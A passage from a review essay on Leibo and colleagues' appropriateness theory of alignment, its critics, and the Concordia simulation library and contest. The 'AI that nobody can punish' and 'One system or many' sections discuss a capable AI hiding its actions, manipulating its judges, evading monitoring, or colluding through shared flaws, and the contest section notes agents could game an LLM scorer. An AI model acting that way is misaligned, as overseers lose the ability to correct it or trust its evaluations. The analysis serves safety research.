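Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) then moved the argument from technology to philosophy in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They took the image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like getting a clearer view of some deep truth. Leibo and colleagues argue that much thinking about alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning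 ability, and free from bias and coercion, would come to agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. They suspect that safety researchers could give up convergence and keep the rest of their subject, just as geometers can replace the postulate and get a different but consistent geometry. They also doubt that the axiom is true, because some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

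On this view, an AI system typically fails by behaving in a way that doesn't suit its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be just what a user wants from a comedy-writing assistant, but the same joke from a company's technical-support assistant is unacceptable. The underlying model could be identical. If it can't tell which setting it is in, its developer has to make it bland enough for the strictest one, and then it writes poor comedy. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles:

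- Contextual grounding: AI systems need information about their surroundings, such as the place, people's roles and current events.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have a defined share of the decisions.

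The first principle clearly reduces privacy. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that techniques such as processing data on the user's own device could limit the loss.

### An AI that nobody can punish

These principles work for the joke because the developer can correct the assistant. The main objection concerns an AI system that has become too capable for that:

1. Norms hold largely because people can sanction those who break them.
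2. A sanction works only if someone notices the violation and can respond in a way that affects the violator.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could hide what it does, manipulate the people who judge it, or become too powerful to punish.
4. An AI's good behaviour while people can still sanction it is therefore no assurance of good behaviour later.

The first premise follows closely from the theory, which defines norms by patterns of sanctions. Defenders of the theory could answer that people also keep norms out of habit when nobody is watching, and that an AI might do the same. But developers would need to know that the habit would survive once nobody could sanction the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the quilt paper pointed out that getting a superintelligence to follow human norms under those conditions may not be so different from getting it to accept a bare minimum of human values,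 such as not killing people, which is the alignment problem again.

Leibo and colleagues anticipated the third premise. They asked what happens when AI systems can "shape, manipulate, or simply ignore" feedback, and proposed that feedback be decentralized and become stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. They don't explain how to build feedback with that property.

In their broader answer, they assume that some misalignment will remain in any superintelligence, because no objective that developers can write down captures everything people want, and they ask how to keep it from causing violent instability. They also treat power-seeking AI as part of a general problem, the concentration of power in any person, group, machine or alliance of these. They expect the incentive to seek power to arise in any complex society and think it may be impossible to remove it from each individual, so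 they prioritize building institutions that keep anyone from becoming dominant.

This answers part of the objection. It doesn't depend on the AI being well-meaning, and it suits a world in which many systems of similar strength check one another and problems develop slowly enough for institutions to respond. It is much weaker against one system that becomes far more capable than the rest. A human ruler who seizes power still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, but an AI that could do their work would not need them.

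There may also be fewer independent checks than the quilt metaphor implies. Leibo and colleagues accept that many specialized systems could branch off from one foundation model, whose provider would maintain basic safety guardrails. A hidden flaw in that model could then appear in every system built on it, causing systems meant to restrain one another to fail together or collude. Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks also describes this danger. And because the guardrails have to hold in every setting, the proposal still depends on solving a version of the problem it sets aside.

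### The replies on LessWrong

When Leibo and colleagues posted the quilt paper on LessWrong in 2025, several readers thought it misdescribed the view it attacked. One wrote that rational agents can have any values, so few rationalists see a need for people to agree on them, and that coherent extrapolated volition means acting where human values already cohere. Leibo replied that the theory rejects this treatment of values as arbitrary inputs, because social life shapes them. He added that anyone looking for where human values cohere has to look from inside one culture, and that people in another culture could not tell the result from an imposition.

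Another reader objected that alignment researchers are trying to give AI human goals, not to discover an objective morality. The reader quoted the very low standard for success in Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Leibo answered that researchers may say they recognize the difference and still implicitly assume the two aims are the same.

The critics have the stronger argument here. Leibo's point about culture is a real problem for coherent extrapolated volition, but a developer who only wants an AI not to kill everyone doesn't need humanity to converge on a single ethics.

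Convergence on values is also not the only alternative to the quilt. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach under ideal bargaining. One way to score an arrangement x is to multiply together what each of the N parties gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

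Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

An arrangement that gives two parties gains of 4 each scores 16, while one that gives them 9 and 1 scores 9, although its total is larger. Because the ideal agreement is hard to work out, a real system would choose among shortcuts, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation, by weighing the expected score against the effort each one takes. This gives the system a common standard to aim at without requiring anyone to change their values. The approach needs utilities as inputs, which is the assumption that appropriateness theory is meant to avoid. The two camps still overlap, since Julia Haas co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on appropriateness.

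One reader complained that "pleasant talk of how to make chatbots polite" missed the point. This reader expected superhuman AI to be acting autonomously before 2028, and did not expect humanity to stay in control for long afterwards. Leibo replied that impoliteness is just a common form of inappropriate behaviour today, and that the possible harm will grow massively as people give AI systems more authority. He expects lessons from moderating chatbots to transfer to those systems. The objection about sanctions is a reason to doubt this, because a developer can retrain or withdraw a chatbot at any time. The reader mostly agreed with the theory and objected chiefly to the 2024 paper's forecast that societies made up only of AI systems were an unlikely outcome on Earth. Leibo conceded that this forecast doesn't really follow from the theory.

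Mo Putera found the cooperative vision appealing but considered some practices "just moral atrocities full stop", and would oppose communities that see them as essential to their culture rather than compromise. Leibo answered other readers but not this comment. The quilt paper partly answers it by denying that "anything goes" and defending the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes as a principle that protects pluralism. It also mentions the forced desegregation of American institutions as a case in which state power kept a disliked law in place.

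So the theory allows people to oppose an atrocity, but it less easily explains why those who commit it are wrong rather than merely violating other people's norms. The 2024 paper accepts that appropriateness can stabilize bad behaviour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes models that represent values only as preferences, because in such models the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift rather than progress. That criticism is directed at preferences, not appropriateness, but a theory that treats morality as a contingent human invention faces the same objection.

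### One system or many

Safety researchers were arguing about whether to focus on single systems or on groups well before the quilt paper. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave the whole field of multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for its helpfulness in preventing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He thought problems involving many AI systems and many people mattered a great deal and urged more work on them, but he doubted that training agents in games would solve them. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who both worked mainly on aligning individual systems, questioned his priorities in the comments.

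Shah was later first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's technical approach to severe risks from highly capable AI. It sorts these risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and largely leaves aside structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems. In the paper's approach to misalignment, developers first try to train an aligned model, then monitor it and restrict its access so that it can do less harm if the training has failed.

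The quilt paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of DeepMind's safety researchers, but both papers plan for misalignment that training fails to remove. Developers could both contain the system, as Shah and colleagues propose, and strengthen the society around it, as Leibo and colleagues propose. Containment more directly addresses an AI that might escape sanctions, because it aims to keep the system within their reach, though a very capable system might also evade the monitoring.

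*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to joining the two concerns. Two of its five authors, Sébastien Krier and Simon Osindero, also co-wrote the quilt paper. The paper argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, none of which has it alone, so developers who evaluated only individual agents could miss a dangerously capable system. It proposes that agents trade with one another in closed or partly closed "sandbox" economies, with market rules, audits, reputations and oversight. The use of reputations is open to the same objection as the quilt, because a bad reputation is a sanction and depends on agents caring what others think, but the walls of the sandbox don't depend on that.

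## Concordia, and whether simulations with language models are valid

Leibo's group has implemented the theory of appropriateness in Concordia, an open-source software library from 2023. It lets researchers set up a small society in which language models play the people. Its design comes from tabletop role-playing games, where players say what their characters try to do, and a game master describes the world and decides what happens. In Concordia, language models can act as both the players and the game master.

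*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's second version. Every character and the game master are made of interchangeable components, such as a memory, a plan or a sense of identity. Each component is a piece of Python code that can query a language model.

### One turn of a simulation

In one haggling scene from a 2024 contest, Maeve is selling bruised apples and Linnea thinks one coin each is enough. A turn like Maeve's runs as follows:

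1. The game master tells Maeve what she can see and hear, here Linnea's offer, and her memory component stores it.
2. The game master asks what Maeve does. Her components retrieve relevant memories, such as what she paid for the apples, and put questions to the language model. A basic Concordia agent uses three: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person is Maeve, and what does a person like Maeve do in this situation?
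3. One component combines the answers into a single action in words. Maeve replies that one coin is a bit low and asks for one and a quarter.
4. The game master decides what happens. It can let the language model narrate freely, or apply rules that a programmer has written, for instance to calculate each trader's profit.
5. The game master describes the result to the characters who would notice it, and it enters their memories. Linnea's next decision starts from there.

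Characters in Concordia can act in turn, all at once or on their own schedules, and a character can also be a company or a court. Even a standard example with two to four agents takes more than a thousand lines of Python, so the United Nations University has made a version of Concordia that people can use by filling in forms.

### From a social question to a measurement

Leibo and colleagues propose a way to use such simulations to study society. A language model first turns a general idea, such as collective action in a union negotiation, into particular people in particular circumstances. Concordia then simulates what they do. Finally, researchers combine the records of individual behaviour into a measurement of the group, such as how many workers went on strike. Similar schemes already existed in sociology, notably in the work of James Coleman. Using a language model to create the people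 is new, and it means that a stereotype about strikers can enter the study before the simulation begins.

Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between "Evaluationists", who use simulations to test AI systems, "Simulationists", who use them to understand the real world, and "Dramatists", who want a good story. They warn that a single scenario cannot serve all these purposes equally well.

Whether a simulation with language models is valid depends on its purpose. In a test of AI agents, the models themselves are being studied, so they don't have to resemble people, but their behaviour in the test has to be a guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Researchers who use the models to draw conclusions about people have to show that the models are an adequate substitute for those people.

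### Testing AI agents: the 2024 contest

The main test of AI agents in Concordia was a public contest, the successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Concordia Contest 2024*, listed skills such as promise-keeping, negotiation, compromise and sanctioning. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), with Leibo as last author, report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

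Every final agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Contestants wrote only the code around it, which controlled what the agent remembered and what it asked itself before acting. Sharing one model kept wealthier teams from buying an advantage, and it made the contest a comparison of ways to build an agent rather than of language models.

The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. As in Melting Pot, they met unfamiliar characters, whom they sometimes outnumbered and sometimes did not. The 2023 contest had rewarded teams that did well at strangers' expense. This time the organisers tried to design scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains to share with others, so that its score could measure cooperation.

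The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 submissions did better than the best ready-made agent. But in the statistical analysis by Smith and colleagues, only five did clearly better than a ready-made "rational agent".

Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the ready-made one mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also got distracted or lost track of their goals. Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the contest tested cooperation. That is plausible, but a small model could also have struggled just because those scenarios were complicated.

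The rankings were unstable. The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, had placed anywhere from second to thirteenth in the preliminary round, depending on how the organisers combined the results. Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses against each opponent, put one agent first in that round but last in the six-agent final, behind the ready-made agent. However, all the ranking methods gave the same top three in the final.

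A deeper weakness was that a language model scored each agent, based on events that the game master had narrated. Reproducing the results requires only Gemma 2 9B, so the same small model seems to have played the characters, narrated the events and scored the outcome. An agent could then raise its score by sounding cooperative to a model with the same blind spots. Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate agents for traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher ratings tended to have higher scores. This agreement is weak support for either measure because both relied on a language model's judgement, and no people took part in the evaluation.

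Several contestants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so they may have tailored their agents to the practice set. The final used only 14 scenarios, all in text. The scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the contest used Gemma 2 9B, which was a small model even in 2024. The contest's lasting contribution is the set of scenarios, which researchers can run again with current models and human judges.

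### Drawing conclusions about people

Social scientists have long built agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple agents follow rules and their interactions produce a pattern. Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation is the most famous. Critics complained that the agents were too simple and that researchers rarely checked the results against real data. Language models make the agents more lifelike. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* whether language models also help researchers check the results.

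Larooij and Törnberg searched earlier surveys, followed up references, and searched the Scopus database for studies in which several language-model agents interact and are meant to represent human behaviour. They kept 35. Of these, 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, in which the study's own authors, paid online workers or a language model judged whether the behaviour was believable. Another group only pointed out that the results resembled some familiar social pattern. None of the 35 tested how much the results change when the settings do, a sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary. Most relied on a single run, although the same prompt can produce different behaviour each time.

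Comparing a simulation with real data doesn't validate it if researchers compare the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulated social media. Researchers typically want to know how a platform's algorithm affects its users, but they check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. To study the algorithm, they need to check when simulated users react and to whom. One study that did compare behaviour found that its agents showed stronger herd behaviour than people do.

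Larooij and Törnberg also argue that a simulation can be useful either because it closely matches a real case or because it is so simple that anyone can see why it produces its result, as with Schelling's model. In their view, simulations with language models are hard to match to data and too opaque to work as simple explanations. By this standard, Leibo's older gridworld games have an advantage, because researchers can at least inspect every reward and rule. But Larooij and Törnberg accept that language models could let researchers study subjects that simple agents can't represent, such as the role of stories in social life.

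*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of check that the reviewed studies lacked. In one experiment, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed the layout of this description but not its meaning. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agents described in a bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents described in a paragraph.

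This effect was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have thought the result was solid. Other changes mattered less. Rewriting the record of earlier rounds in a different form usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

The second experiment put 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation on a simulated social network. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the weighted share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Starting with a slightly more segregated network raised the share from 46.2% to 54.2%, which turned a mostly mixed network into a mostly divided one. Ye and colleagues don't count the second result as a fault, because real networks differ in the same way. The effect of the bullet points is much more damaging, because the layout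 of a prompt doesn't correspond to any fact about society.

Neither the review nor these experiments examined Concordia. Larooij and Törnberg left out papers that present a framework, and Concordia is not among their 35 studies. Ye and colleagues tested two simulations of their own. But Concordia's characters also consist of written descriptions and memories that a language model reads, which is good reason to suspect the same weakness. Concordia's design should make audits easier, because a researcher can replace one component without changing the rest.

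Ye and colleagues want researchers to check these simulations rather than abandon them. They ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones when it is supposed to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it informs policy. They answer the objection that all research methods are sensitive to such choices by saying that other fields have developed standard ways of testing for this sensitivity.

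Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) give an example of a cautious study in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They simulated AI companies, funders and a regulator responding to benchmark scores. Language models made the organisations' strategic decisions, while fixed rules governed consumers and the market. They drew their statistical conclusions mainly from runs without language models, and used the runs with language models to examine the reasoning behind decisions. They found that keeping a benchmark's contents private usually brought scores closer to user satisfaction, but sometimes did the opposite. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and assessed it partly with criteria that Concordia's developers had adapted for such simulations.

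### Whether simulated people vary enough

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues defended the method in a 2025 position paper, *LLM social simulations are a promising research method*. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Persona Generators*, both for that promise and for a serious problem, that language models tend to give a narrow range of stereotypical or agreeable answers. *Persona Generators*, which Leibo co-wrote, also contains the most direct evidence about Concordia.

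Paglieri and colleagues gave simulated people a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and compared the results with those of 1,000 real respondents. They created 100 simulated people with each of five methods and measured how much of the real respondents' range each group covered.

| Source of the simulated people | Human range covered |
|---|---|
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% |
| Generator adapted from Concordia's default | 44.0% |
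| Dataset based on US population statistics | 51.5% |
| Generator that Claude Opus 4.6 revised for diversity | 54.1% |
| The new "persona generator" | 62.9% |

A sample of 100 real people would also miss part of the range that 1,000 cover, so the simulation doesn't account for the whole shortfall. But this limit applied equally to all five methods, and Concordia's did worse than every other method except bare names. Behaviour also lacked variety, as characters from the older methods stayed polite and cooperative when a distracted driver badly damaged their car.

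The new generator first assigns each person a position on the relevant scales, such as budget or diet for customers of a food-delivery app, and then writes a fuller description of each person. To improve it, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Versions scored higher when the simulated people gave more varied answers to questionnaires on many subjects. The best version also produced more varied answers to questionnaires that had not been used to improve it, and 98% of its Big Five personas stayed within the range of real people.

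This is a real improvement, and it may be most of what a developer needs to test a product against unusual customers. Conclusions about a society also depend on how common each type of person is, and a simulated town could contain every type in the wrong proportions. Paglieri and colleagues point out that researchers can resample a varied population to match any target, but they would need human data to know the target. The personality test also assessed each simulated person separately and erased their memory after each question, so it can't show whether a more varied group would interact more realistically.

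### A possible circularity

Even with better personas, simulations that use Concordia's basic agents could not confirm Leibo's theory that people produce behaviour much as language models produce text, because they are built on that assumption. The agents are language models that answer the theory's own three questions. If simulated workers developed a norm against strike-breaking, the result would show that such agents can produce the norm, but not that people produce it in the same way. This objection is inferred from the theory and the software; Larooij and Törnberg and Ye and colleagues do not make it.

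No simulation can prove the mechanism it assumes. One built from rational agents, for example, can't prove that people are rational. Language models add a difficulty because their training data includes accounts of strikes. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce an event from its training data instead of generating it through the agents' interaction. A failed simulation would not disprove the theory either, since a defender could blame the particular model or the personas.

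Data from people could help, especially where rival theories make different predictions. Ye and colleagues found that their agents cooperated more when the same payoffs were described in moral terms. Leibo's theory suggests that people would respond similarly, because the wording changes what kind of situation they think they are in. A rational-choice model based only on payoffs predicts no change. Researchers could write new descriptions and publish the simulation's forecast for each, including how much individuals will differ, before running the experiment with people. Accurate forecasts would count against the payoff-only model, though a richer rational-choice model might still explain the result.

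In 2025, Leibo, Oliver Slumbers and Marco Janssen simulated Port of Mars, a game used in an experiment with people. Paglieri and colleagues cite the simulation as a case in which agents mirrored human behaviour. A forecast published before anyone has played would be stronger evidence, because the results could not be in the model's training data.
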